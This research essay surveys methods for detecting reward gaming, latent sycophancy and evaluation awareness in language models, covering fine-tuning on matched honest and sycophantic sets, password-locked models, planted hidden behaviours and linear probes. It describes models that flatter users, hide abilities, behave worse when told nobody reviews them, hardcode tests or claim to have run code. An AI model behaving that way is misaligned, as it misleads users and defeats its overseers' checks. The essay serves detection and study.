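Continuing to train shows which policy lasts, but only if some training pressure still favours one over the other. Once a model earns full reward with a mixture of honest work and exploits, GRPO no longer updates it, and it may keep that mixture indefinitely. A small penalty on parameter change provides the needed pressure. The experimenter can then reward both policies equally and start some runs from a mostly honest model and others from a mostly gaming one. If all the runs end with the same policy, the starting point can't explain the result.

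Even this depends on when training stops. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that some networks generalised, then stopped generalising on the same dataset after very long training without weight decay. So a policy that lasts for ten times the original run may still be lost later.

### When speed is the right quantity

The strongest objection to these repairs is that they may measure something developers don't need to know. A developer wants to know what one planned run will produce, given its starting model, scorer, optimiser and number of steps, and that run will include the head start that the repairs remove. If gaming reaches onset at step 80 and training ends at step 300, it doesn't matter that an honest policy would have needed less norm or taken over at step 30,000. An early lead can also determine the final outcome, as in the run by Lyu and colleagues where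 the model stopped producing a higher-reward exploit before that exploit could spread.

For predicting a particular run, this objection is right, and measuring speed under the actual recipe is better than measuring norm. Even then, another policy can later replace the first one to spread, as the takeovers in other runs showed. The objection doesn't cover predictions about other models. Song and Ye reversed which solution a network learned first by changing only its size. A developer who measures learning speed on a small model and then trains a large one could therefore predict the wrong order, even with the same data and scorer.

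## Using small fine-tuning sets to see how latent honest and sycophantic behaviour is

Supervised fine-tuning can show how close a model already is to a behaviour, even if the model would never produce it by chance, because the training set supplies the examples. Suppose four examples about geography are enough to make a model agree with users' mistakes about medicine and history too. Four examples can't have taught it much, so it probably had most of the behaviour already. If it needs hundreds of examples and still agrees only with mistakes about geography, it probably had much less of the behaviour before fine-tuning.

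*Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear. It is a gaming policy when the people scoring a model's answers prefer ones that agree with them. A sentence or two can show either sycophancy or honesty, so an experimenter can write both kinds of answer to the same question and compare how many fine-tuning examples the model needs to learn each behaviour.

### Writing matched training sets

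The experimenter first finds facts the model knows by asking each question neutrally in several wordings and keeping the questions it nearly always answers correctly. If the model did not reliably know an answer, it might agree with a mistaken user out of ignorance rather than sycophancy, and fine-tuning on the correct answer would teach it a new fact as well as a way of responding.

In each training prompt, a user states a belief and asks about it. If the user thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, the honest answer could be "No, the capital is Canberra" and the sycophantic one "Yes, the capital is Sydney". The two answers should have the same length, tone and structure. Otherwise the model could learn one set faster because its answers are shorter or closer to the model's usual style. It is especially important to match praise, because if only the sycophantic answers flatter the user,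 a model could learn to flatter while staying accurate.

The user should be right in about half of the prompts, and both sets should give the same answer to those prompts. If every user were wrong, the model could fit the honest set by always contradicting people and the sycophantic set by always stating falsehoods. A set with one example can't contain both kinds of user, so the tests have to detect these policies by including users who are right and questions where the user states no belief. A model that has learned to state falsehoods will get the questions with no stated belief wrong too.

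Fine-tuning sets of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 examples cover a wide range of sizes with few runs. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the same model, and the honest and sycophantic runs use the same prompts, order, number of passes and optimiser settings. Some examples shift the model's behaviour much more than others, so the smallest sizes need many random draws, perhaps 20 each.

The tests then move gradually away from the training data. The closest use new facts in the same format, others use new topics, and the most distant use new formats, such as a user asking for comments on an essay containing a false claim or objecting to a correct answer. Prompts that only hint at what the user would like to hear are also useful. A model can agree with a stated belief by following a fixed rule of copying it, but to agree with an unstated one it has to infer what this user probably thinks, which requires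 something like an evaluator model.

### Controls for starting rate, format and random labels

Honest and sycophantic behaviour rarely start at the same rate, so equal gains in percentage points can mean different amounts of learning. A rise from 80% to 90% multiplies the odds by 2.25, but a rise from 20% to 30% multiplies them by only about 1.7. The experimenter can compare changes in log odds, or select prompts on which the model agrees with the user about half the time before fine-tuning. Selecting prompts starts both policies at about the same rate, but the result then applies only to borderline cases.

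The first few examples also teach the model a format, such as starting with "Yes" or "No" and stopping after one sentence. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) recommends scoring only the answer part of the output, or teaching the format separately beforehand. Here, the experimenter could fine-tune the model on neutral questions in the same format, then start the fine-tuning in both directions from that copy.

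In a third control, a coin flip decides whether each prompt with a mistaken user gets the honest or the sycophantic answer, so neither policy fits the data. Any change this causes in how the model treats mistaken users in new prompts comes from fine-tuning in general or from learning that the two answers are equally common. The real sets need to have a larger effect than this control.

### Counting bits instead of examples

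A count of examples treats a three-word answer and a page of working as equal. Donoway and colleagues count bits instead. The loss on an answer is −log<sub>2</sub> p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to it, so an answer with a probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits and one with a probability of 1/16 costs 4. To get the running prediction cost, the experimenter records the loss on each example just before training on it, then adds up the losses:

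MDL = Σ ℓ(θ<sub>i−1</sub>; x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>)

Here x<sub>i</sub> and y<sub>i</sub> are the i-th prompt and answer, θ<sub>i−1</sub> is the model after training on the earlier examples, and ℓ is the loss. The sum is called the minimum description length (MDL) because it is the number of bits one person would use to send the answers to another who has the same prompts and an identical copy of the model. The sender encodes each answer using the model's current predictions, and both people then train their copies on it, so they end up with identical trained models.

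Even the finished model can't predict every answer perfectly, so part of this cost would remain however much the model learned. The excess description length (EDL) subtracts that part:

EDL = MDL − n × L<sub>test</sub>

L<sub>test</sub> is the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind, and n is the number of training examples. The finished model may have been trained on the full set many times, but MDL counts only the first pass. In the invented results below, both finished models have a test loss of 0.5 bits.

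| Training set | Loss on each of five examples (bits) | MDL | Five new examples | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 2.0, 1.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sycophantic answers | 4.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 6.6 | 2.5 | 4.1 |

The model absorbs 2.5 bits from the honest set and 4.1 from the sycophantic set. All of the difference comes from the first sycophantic answer, which was less likely than the first honest one before fine-tuning. After one example, the model predicts sycophantic answers better than honest ones. It started further from sycophancy but learned it faster, so reporting only the totals would wrongly suggest that sycophancy is harder to learn.

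Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is never negative on average, under two assumptions. The training and test examples must be independent draws from the same distribution, and each update must not, on average, raise the expected loss on new examples. A large learning rate or heavy overfitting can break the second assumption, so a clearly negative EDL is a sign that training made the model's predictions worse. Because of the first assumption, the experimenter should measure L<sub>test</sub> on held-out prompts like the training ones, and can report results on new topics and formats separately, as rates of behaviour.

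MDL also depends on the training algorithm. A very low learning rate keeps the losses high for longer, which raises MDL even on the same data. A single run gives only an estimate, and its random error per example shrinks as 1/√n, so results from sets of one or four examples are also noisy when measured in bits.

An EDL close to zero can mean that the model learned nothing or that it had nothing left to learn, so it needs to be read alongside the change in behaviour. A low EDL with a large, broad change suggests that the behaviour was already latent.

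### What the toy models predict

In one of the simplified cases Donoway and colleagues use to show how EDL behaves, the labels are random. EDL should then be zero, because nothing in the training answers helps to predict new ones, but it is exactly zero only if the model already treats the labels as random. A model that gives the honest answer 80% probability needs an average of 1.32 bits to encode a coin-flip label, and 1 bit once it has learned that both answers are equally common. The same effect appears in real models. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, to memorise random token sequences that need at least 704 bits each. On the largest dataset for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the adapter didn't fully learn any sequence, yet the number of bits needed to encode an unseen one fell from 1,068 to about 840. A random-label run therefore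 gives a baseline that may be somewhat above zero.

One example can be enough to show a model which rule to follow. Suppose a model gives equal probability to 16 rules for responding, and only one of them would produce the answer in the example. That answer takes 4 bits to encode, and the model can then predict all later answers. A plain "yes" seldom singles out one rule, because about half of the possible rules would produce it. The paper's formal version assumes that only one rule fits the example and that the rules are spread evenly over the possible answers. Both assumptions can hold only if there are as many possible answers as rules, so the result suits long, distinctive answers better than yes-or-no ones.

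EDL also depends on the mix of test prompts. A rule that saves Δ bits on a share π of the inputs lowers the average loss by πΔ. If a model learned to flatter users only about their poems, and poems made up 2% of the test prompts, a saving of 5 bits on each would lower the average by 0.1 bits. EDL would look small even though the change on poems was large.

The most useful case for comparing policies is a behaviour that a model has to learn in separate pieces. Suppose a model has to see at least one example from each of K topics, and saves one bit on a topic once it has seen an example from it. The table shows the expected EDL per example when one rule covers every topic and when the model has to learn 20 topics one by one.

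| Training examples | One rule for all topics | 20 separate topics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| 256 | 0.004 | 0.08 |

With one rule, the first example is enough to learn it, and the average falls from then on. With 20 topics, the average rises at first because each new topic lowers the test loss for all the examples so far. It peaks at around 34 examples, then falls as examples become redundant. Sycophancy might resemble the one-rule case in the left column, since agreeing with the user works the same way on every subject. Honesty might too, if the model can already tell internally what is true and only needs to rely on that.

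The two patterns are not sharply distinct. A behaviour with three topics would peak at three examples, but an experimenter whose smallest set had 16 would see only the decline after that peak. This is a good reason to start with a single example.

### How eliciting and teaching differed in experiments

Donoway and colleagues call the first pattern *eliciting* an ability the model already has, and the second *teaching* it a new one. They preview results from a companion study with Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and a model pretrained on simple stories. As the dataset grew, EDL per token fell steadily when fine-tuning elicited an ability, but rose at first when it taught one. Shuffling the labels brought EDL close to zero.

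*Bits That Count*, which appears to be that companion study, reports that a few bits from a single example could often bring out a large part of a model's best performance on abilities it already had. Teaching a model new abilities to a similar level took orders of magnitude more information. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning.

The strongest evidence comes from changing what a model knows beforehand. The researchers first taught a model a skill in one form, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol, and then tested it on a related task. The related task now showed the eliciting pattern, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This makes it much less likely that the patterns only reflect how hard the tasks are.

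A second line of evidence comes from limiting how many parameters training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training a few thousand to a few tens of thousands closed 95% of it. So few parameters have little room to encode a new skill, but changing them can be enough to make a model use a skill it already has.

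Methods that train few parameters began to do worse than full fine-tuning at 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter when eliciting, but only above 1 bit when teaching. The early decline in elicitation is probably not due to a lack of storage space. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* found that adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B stored 2 bits of random data per parameter, and the true capacity may be higher. Donoway and colleagues leave the cause of the decline open. Until someone explains it, experimenters shouldn't use these thresholds to decide whether sycophancy was latent.

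### Checking the method on abilities known to be hidden

Nobody knows in advance how latent sycophancy is. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created models in which they knew how latent an ability was. They trained the models to perform well only if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For example, a 7-billion-parameter Deepseek model wrote good code with the password and imitated the poor code of Pythia-1B without it. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and measured how much of their ability returned.

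For programming, mathematics and finding mistakes in code, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability, and 512 were not much better than four. For multiple-choice questions, the models needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a single letter carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. A sycophancy test with one-word answers could therefore need hundreds of examples even if the behaviour is entirely latent, which is another reason to record bits.

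The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Models trained on the answers of a weaker model, Llama 7B, did better than Llama 7B but often performed far worse than they could with the password. Code critiques also fell short of the locked model's best, probably because the model couldn't imitate the reference critiques well. If people wrote the honest answers in the design above and a language model wrote the sycophantic ones, the difference in authorship could determine the result. It would be safer to have the model under study write both sets, following instructions, and then edit them to match.

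Fine-tuning can also partly unlock a model without any good examples. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on more of the weak answers these models already imitated, correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Small gains after training on one or four examples are therefore weak evidence that anything specific to those examples caused them.

Training on one topic usually restored the hidden abilities in others. Training on one area of mathematics restored the other areas, and unlocking often spread between subjects even when each had its own password. But examples from a subject that had not been locked were not very effective at restoring the locked abilities, even though those abilities were still there. A behaviour that fails to spread to the tested topics may therefore still be latent in them, so it is worth trying more than one training topic.

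How a behaviour became hidden also affects how much data is needed to bring it back. The experimenters trained tiny transformers to apply sequences of simple functions. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later through fine-tuning. The larger models were all locked through fine-tuning, so the single-demonstration results may underestimate the data needed to recover abilities that ordinary training has hidden. The experimenters had also specifically trained the strong behaviour, which may have made it easier to bring back.

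*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) later compared fine-tuning with methods that need fewer resources. Prompting was enough to reveal hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but on programming, according to the researchers' summary, only fine-tuning brought out the ability of a new type of locked model. So a little fine-tuning can still bring out a behaviour that no prompt reveals.

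### Fine-tuning on sycophantic examples

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to sycophancy. They trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to ignore logical flaws in a user's reasoning, but only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review its responses. They also trained a control model without the hidden behaviour, and made four more pairs for behaviours such as failing to finish a task or leaving out clear risks. Ten attempts to expose the behaviours by manipulating the prompt didn't separate the models that had them from their controls.

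The experimenters then fine-tuned each model on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, without the special system prompt. They updated only a random fraction of the parameters, and every ten steps a language model judged the answers to held-out prompts. When 5% of the parameters could change, the model with hidden sycophancy became sycophantic faster than its control, as did the models for the other four behaviours. When all the parameters could change, the difference disappeared because the control learned the behaviour too, and when too few could change, neither model learned anything.

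Full fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can make two models look alike when only one had the behaviour beforehand. In the matched design, a difference between honesty and sycophancy could disappear at 256 examples for the same reason, so the small sets are the informative ones. Repeating the fine-tuning on the larger sets while training only 5% or 10% of the parameters would provide a second measurement.

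The comparison with the control may exaggerate how latent the behaviour was. For the pair about leaving out risks, the control had learned to warn users in every situation. If the sycophancy control had learned to point out flaws every time, some of its slowness would come from unlearning that habit. Fine-tuning a third model with neither kind of training would show how much.

Kane and colleagues also tested seven models that other researchers had made from Qwen3-14B, each with a different hidden behaviour. These models learned related behaviours faster than the original Qwen3-14B did. One had a hidden tendency to hardcode test cases and was fine-tuned on examples of using a forbidden archive of answers. The method can therefore detect a tendency to game tests without examples of the exact exploit. Kane and colleagues chose these seven models because their hidden behaviours were clear, so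 weaker tendencies may be harder to detect.

They also tried the method on unplanted behaviours that other researchers had already found. One of these is that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training only 5% of the adapter's parameters on examples of this produced 64% of the effect of training the whole adapter. For angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. This compares different datasets on the same model, as a comparison of honest and sycophantic answers would, and it has the same weakness: some behaviours are slow to learn even if the model already has them. In the earlier tests, all five models had difficulty learning to leave tasks unfinished, including the one in which the experimenters had hidden that behaviour.

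None of these studies trained the same model on matched honest and sycophantic answers. Kane and colleagues show that sycophancy is more latent in one model than in another, but they had no corresponding set of honest answers. Their definition of sycophancy is also narrower, covering flaws in reasoning but not agreement with false facts. Their results therefore don't settle which policy is easier to elicit in an ordinary chat model.

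### When few examples are enough but reward is not

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock their models with rewards instead of demonstrations. In one method, the model answered 640 problems, a program selected the 64 best answers, and the model trained on those before the next round. Over 50 rounds, this recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and critiques. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, because Pythia-1B is so poor at mathematics that the imitation rarely produced a correct solution, although a few demonstrations had been enough for the same task. When the locked model produced random tokens, the reward training had nothing useful to reinforce.

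As a behaviour becomes rarer, the number of samples needed to see it grows much faster than the number of bits needed to encode it. A one-token answer with a probability of one in a million takes about 20 bits to encode as a training example, and one or two examples might make it common. Reinforcement learning with 256 answers per step would need about 3,900 steps on average to produce it once. At one in a billion, the example takes only 10 more bits, but reinforcement learning would need a thousand times as many steps. For longer answers, the bits also encode the exact wording, so their number doesn't convert directly into propensity.

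A behaviour can therefore have a low count even if reward training would never find it, or would find it and then not keep it. EleutherAI's fine-tuned Qwen model could find many new exploits when asked to, but seldom used them otherwise. To predict what reward training will do, the experimenter still has to measure the propensity and the acceptance rate.

A low number of examples also doesn't show that a behaviour is simple. One demonstration restored much of a model's mathematical ability because the model had already learned the mathematics in pretraining. The number of examples, like the size of the parameter change, measures the distance from one particular starting model. If that is a chat model, it already reflects whatever the developer did to make it truthful or agreeable. If honesty took four examples in the chat model and 64 in its base model, the developer's later training would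 account for much of honesty's advantage.

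## Probing checkpoints for when a model begins to represent its evaluator

Fine-tuning a model on small datasets shows how close it is to sycophancy, but not whether it copies the user's claim or uses an internal representation of its evaluator, the user, to predict which answer they will approve of. Researchers can look for this representation with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next). Probing a series of checkpoints can show roughly when the representation appears, and whether it does so before or after the model starts to game its score.

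### How a linear probe works

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used one of the simplest kinds of probe. It starts from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on every prompt and record its activations at one layer, at the last token.
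2. For each pair, subtract the activations for the evaluator version from those for the user version.
3. Average these differences and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction in the space of activations.
4. Score a new prompt by multiplying its activations by the direction, number by number, and adding up the products.

Suppose a layer has two activations instead of the thousands in a real one. In one pair of prompts, the activations are (3, 1) for the user version and (1, 1) for the evaluator version, a difference of (2, 0). In another pair, they are (4, 3) and (2, 1), a difference of (2, 2). The average difference, (2, 1), is the probe's direction. A new prompt with activations (3, 2) scores 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8, and one with (1, 2) scores 4, so the probe rates the first as more like ordinary use and the second as more like an evaluation. Scaling the direction to length 1 would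 shrink both scores by the same factor.

The usual measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For this probe, it equals the probability that a randomly chosen ordinary prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen evaluation prompt. Suppose three ordinary prompts score 5, 4 and 2, and three evaluation prompts score 3, 1 and 0. The ordinary prompt scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score evaluation prompts higher than ordinary ones.

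A probe's score is fair only if the test prompts played no part in building the probe, including the choice of layer. If the experimenter picks the best of 80 layers by its score on the test prompts, that score will be inflated. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which probes for whether a model takes a statement to be true, picks layers by their score on the training data, then checks them by training on three of four subject areas and testing on the fourth.

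### Three things a probe might detect

"The model knows it is being evaluated" can mean at least three things, and each needs different prompts to test it.

| What the model might represent | Prompts that differ only in this |
|---|---|
| Whether the text looks like a test | The same request, laid out as an exam question or as a chat message |
| Who judges the answer | The same exam question, marked by a teacher or by a program |
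| What the judge will accept | The same false answer, sent to a judge who accepts it or to one who rejects it |

A representation is a full evaluator model only if it represents what the judge will accept. An experimenter can detect one only by using cases where the judge accepts something false or rejects something true. If the judge is always right, a probe for acceptance gives the same results as a probe for truth, just as the human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers when the human isn't fooled.

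OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines how its o3 model reasoned about grading and oversight during reinforcement learning. Some of o3's reasoning used "evaluation" and "training" interchangeably. The paper also points out that a model may correctly identify an alignment test but wrongly conclude that it rewards following instructions, when the intended behaviour is to refuse. Even a probe that detected tests perfectly would not show which answer such a model expected to earn reward.

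### Prompts for a grader with known errors

Suppose two graders mark a quiz about capital cities. Grader A has a correct list, while Grader B believes that every country's largest city is its capital.

| Answer for Australia | True? | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | yes | accepts | rejects |
| Sydney | no | rejects | accepts |
| Melbourne | no | rejects | rejects |

Each prompt contains a question, the name of a grader and a proposed answer, and the probe predicts whether that grader will accept the answer. For each grader, the training set has equal numbers of prompts that propose the true capital and prompts that propose the largest city. Half of the true answers, half of the false answers and half of the answers given to each grader are therefore accepted. On this set, a probe that detects only truth, only the grader's name or any weighted sum of the two has an AUROC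 of 0.5. A probe can do better only where the model has combined the two. The Melbourne prompts belong in the test set because they can show whether a probe has learned which false answers Grader B accepts, or only that it accepts false answers.

The prompt should show a few marked answers about other countries, so that the model has to work out the grader's rule and apply it. If the prompt stated the accepted answer, for example by saying that Grader B believes Sydney is the capital, the model would only have to match two words. The experimenter should check beforehand that the model knows both cities. The probe should be tested on countries it wasn't trained on, including some, like France, where the largest city is the capital and both graders accept the same answer.

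In a reinforcement learning experiment, the prompt can leave out the marked answers too and give only the grader's name, so that the model can learn each grader's errors only from the rewards. Swapping the names between runs would guard against one name suggesting a stricter grader.

### A probe that succeeds on vocabulary alone

The wording of a question about someone else's belief can easily give away the answer. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 open models on stories in which one character moves an object and another either sees this or doesn't. The models had to predict where the second character would look for the object. When the last sentence used "thinks" to describe where that character believed the object was, the models did better if the belief was false and worse if it was true. Kouwenhoven and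 colleagues suggest that people often use "thinks" to signal a mistake, because they would otherwise write "knows".

Suppose an experimenter wants a probe for whether a grader's belief is false. The prompts with false beliefs read "The grader thinks the capital of Australia is Sydney", and those with true beliefs read "The grader knows the capital of France is Paris". The probe scores a perfect AUROC of 1 on 100 new countries, but so does a one-line program that looks for the word "thinks". Testing on new countries can't show whether the probe detects false beliefs or only the verb, because the new prompts use the same two verbs.

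The experimenter then rewrites the test prompts so that "thinks" appears in half of the prompts with false beliefs and half of those with true beliefs. The program's score falls to 0.5, and so does the score of a probe that detects only the word. If "thinks" appears only with true beliefs, both scores fall to 0. A probe that detects the mismatch between the belief and the truth would still score 1 in all three tests.

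Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found that layout caused a similar failure in probes for evaluation awareness. She trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the usual way, with benchmark questions as evaluation prompts and real users' chat messages as ordinary ones. She then had another language model rewrite the chat messages in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten messages as evaluations. Rewriting the messages in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template rather than the style.

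When Devbunova trained a new probe on prompts of both kinds in both formats, it mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and correctly labelled every conversational evaluation prompt. She interprets this as evidence that the probe had learned the context, but it may instead have learned to recognise each of the four sources of text. The conversational evaluation prompts were opening lines from MuTual, a set of dialogues for testing reasoning, and an opening line need not contain any sign that it comes from a test. Testing the probe on a source it wasn't trained on would help settle this.

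### Other controls

The program that looks for "thinks" is a *surface baseline*. A stronger version trains a classifier on the counts of all the words in the prompt, along with its length and punctuation. Only the part of the probe's score above this baseline is evidence of anything more than wording. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses the score from single words as a floor and also requires its probe to work on sentence constructions left out of the training set. It is useful to have both checks because a probe can beat a word count by detecting word order or layout.

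Training a probe on random labels checks whether its test score could come from memorisation. With thousands of activations and a few hundred prompts, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly on its training set, even random ones, but it should score about 0.5 on new prompts. A good variant gives every prompt about the same country the same random label. If the probe still predicts these labels on the test set, the same countries appear in both the training and test sets and the probe has memorised their labels.

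Running the probe on an untrained network measures how well it can score when the model has learned nothing. The activations of a network with random parameters still carry information about which words are in the prompt, and its layers mix that information, so the probe may be able to read some combinations of grader and answer by accident. The probe's score on a trained checkpoint has to be clearly higher than its score on the untrained network.

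Probe capacity matters most when a probe is trained to predict what the judge accepts. A probe with several layers could read the truth of the answer and the name of the judge from separate parts of the model's activations and compute the verdict itself. A linear probe can't do this in the capital-city design, so its success is better evidence that the model computed the verdict. Its failure is weaker evidence that the model didn't, because the model might store the verdict in a form that no single direction captures.

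Some studies also compare their probe with random directions. This is worth doing, but a probe that detects only multiple-choice layout would also outperform random directions.

### Probes across model sizes

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied a single model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They trained their main probe on pairs of examples that asked questions such as whether the model was aware of being evaluated. The examples in each pair differed only in whether the reply chose "yes" or "no", and they took the activations at the answer letter. They built a probe like this at each of the model's 80 layers, and did the same with five other training sets.

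Nguyen and colleagues tested the probes on 400 questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which labels prompts as coming from testing or deployment. The main probe had an AUROC of 0.816 at layer 23, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They chose the layer using the same 400 questions, which biases the result upward. But if the questions are evenly split between the two labels, a useless probe's AUROC would vary by only about 0.03 around 0.5, so choosing the best of 80 layers can't explain 0.816.

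Format might explain part of it. The experimenters noticed that prompts the probe classed as tests often contained more structured elements, and that it also classed maths questions from real users as test-like. When they applied the probe to four existing tests of deception, it classed as test-like 100% of the prompts in one, 94% and 81% in two others, and 37% in the fourth. Devbunova's probes labelled none of the prompts from two well-known collections of harmful requests as evaluations. The models and prompts differ, but how a probe classifies a safety test evidently depends a good deal on its training.

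In September 2025, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* applied the method of Nguyen and colleagues to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that evaluation awareness rises with model size according to a power law. It measures awareness as the distance of a probe's AUROC from 0.5 at each model's best layer, so a probe that ranks prompts backwards with an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as one with 0.7. Larger models also tend to have more layers to choose from. The study left out the Qwen models, in which awareness did not rise with size, and GPT-OSS-20B's result depended heavily on the chat template. A general upward trend is plausible, but these choices make the precise power law hard to trust for forecasting larger models.

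Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found a weaker effect of size in 37 open models, but they measured how well the models themselves could judge whether transcripts came from evaluations. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters, while instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, added 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. On Devbunova's prompts, which separate format from context, the best model reached only 0.622, and some that had done well before fell to chance. In a separate analysis, mainly of Gemma models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that pushed the models' own judgements below chance. A low probe score in another small model may therefore be due more to the prompts than to its size.

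### Choosing checkpoints and dating emergence

A model changes fastest early in pretraining, so checkpoints should be closer together there. Pythia, a suite of open models from EleutherAI, has 144 intermediate checkpoints per model. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) used 18 of them, spread over six orders of magnitude in training steps. On average, each is a little over twice as far into training as the one before, so this series can date a change only to within about a factor of two. OLMo, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, allows finer dating. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* probed one of its 1-billion-parameter models every 1,000 steps for the first 36,000 steps. Both families include a checkpoint from before training, which serves as the untrained control. Researchers can begin with widely spaced checkpoints and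 add more around the point where the probe's score rises.

The experimenter can train one probe and apply it to every checkpoint, or train a new one for each. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) uses probes more complex than linear ones to predict whether a model will answer correctly. One type, trained at step 400,000 of a model's pretraining, still had an AUROC of about 0.74 at step 2,627,000. Another type fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints because it was fitted to parameters that had since changed. Training a new probe for each checkpoint avoids this problem, but each probe may pick up a different feature. Using both methods gives more information than using either alone.

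| Old probe on the new checkpoint | New probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| works | works | The information is still in much the same direction |
| fails | works | The information is readable, but the direction has moved or the new probe uses another feature |
| fails | fails | The information isn't readable by a linear probe |

The rule for deciding when a representation has emerged should be fixed in advance, as it should be for the onset of a behaviour. One reasonable rule is that the probe must reach an AUROC of at least 0.75 on prompts in an unfamiliar format, and beat the best baseline by at least 0.1, at two checkpoints in a row. The margin over the baseline matters because baselines differ between targets. Recognising a test from its layout takes almost no learning, so a probe for it could pass 0.75 even in an untrained network. Every checkpoint should also receive the same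 text, including the proposed answer. If each checkpoint wrote its own answers, the probe might detect changes in how the model writes.

### Probes across the stages of Olmo's training

Heidari and colleagues probed six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. For two of them, Olmo3-7B and Olmo3-32B, they also compared four stages of training: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers), and the final reasoning model, Think. They tested the probes on 100 chat messages from real users and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark.

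In all six models, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer. In both Olmo models, the probe already separated the two kinds of prompt at the base stage. Separation improved after supervised fine-tuning and then changed little. The experimenters built a new direction at each stage and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The directions from the three later stages had similarities of at least 0.998 with one another. Their similarity to the base model's direction was 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B model.

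The directions may be nearly identical for reasons unrelated to evaluation. Each later stage starts from the previous stage's parameters, so if training changed those parameters only slightly, most directions would stay nearly the same. Comparing directions for unrelated concepts, such as the language of the prompt, would provide a baseline for this similarity. The larger change between the base model and the next stage could also come partly from the chat template, since the probe reads the last token after the template is applied.

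Heidari and colleagues argue that the probe is unlikely to depend on surface features, because the prompts in each training pair match in style, length and topic. This matching controls for surface features in training, apart from the words for "evaluator" and "user", but not in the test, where, as they acknowledge, MASK and the chat messages differ in all three respects. When they averaged the probe's score over all the prompt's tokens, it ranked MASK prompts backwards in the middle layers of the 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, with an AUROC of about 0.3, although they had set its orientation on two other benchmarks. This suggests that the surface differences matter, because a direction that represented evaluation in general shouldn't reverse from one benchmark to another.

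The probe's scores had little relation to what the models wrote. GPT-5.4 rated each response from 0 to 3 for signs that the model believed it was being tested, and at least 93.9% of each model's responses got 0. Across prompts, the rank correlation between this rating and the probe's score never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value. In four of the six models, it was below the highest value from random directions. This was a hard test for the probe because nearly all the ratings were the same. All 1,000 prompts also came from MASK, and a direction that distinguishes MASK from chat won't necessarily distinguish MASK prompts from each other.

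The ratings depend on the judge's instructions. With a looser 0–100 scale, GPT-5.4 gave a positive score to 57–67% of responses from the fine-tuned Olmo models, compared with 3–6% on the original scale. In a sample of the disagreements, most responses discussed the role the prompt had assigned and never mentioned a test. Ratings on the looser scale correlated just as weakly with the probe.

### What caused the change after fine-tuning

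Heidari and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning plays a critical role in shaping the representation, because the probe improved and the direction moved between the base model and the next checkpoint. But several things changed in that interval, including the training data, the chat format and the habit of reasoning before answering. Finding the cause would require fine-tuning several copies of the base model and changing one of these at a time.

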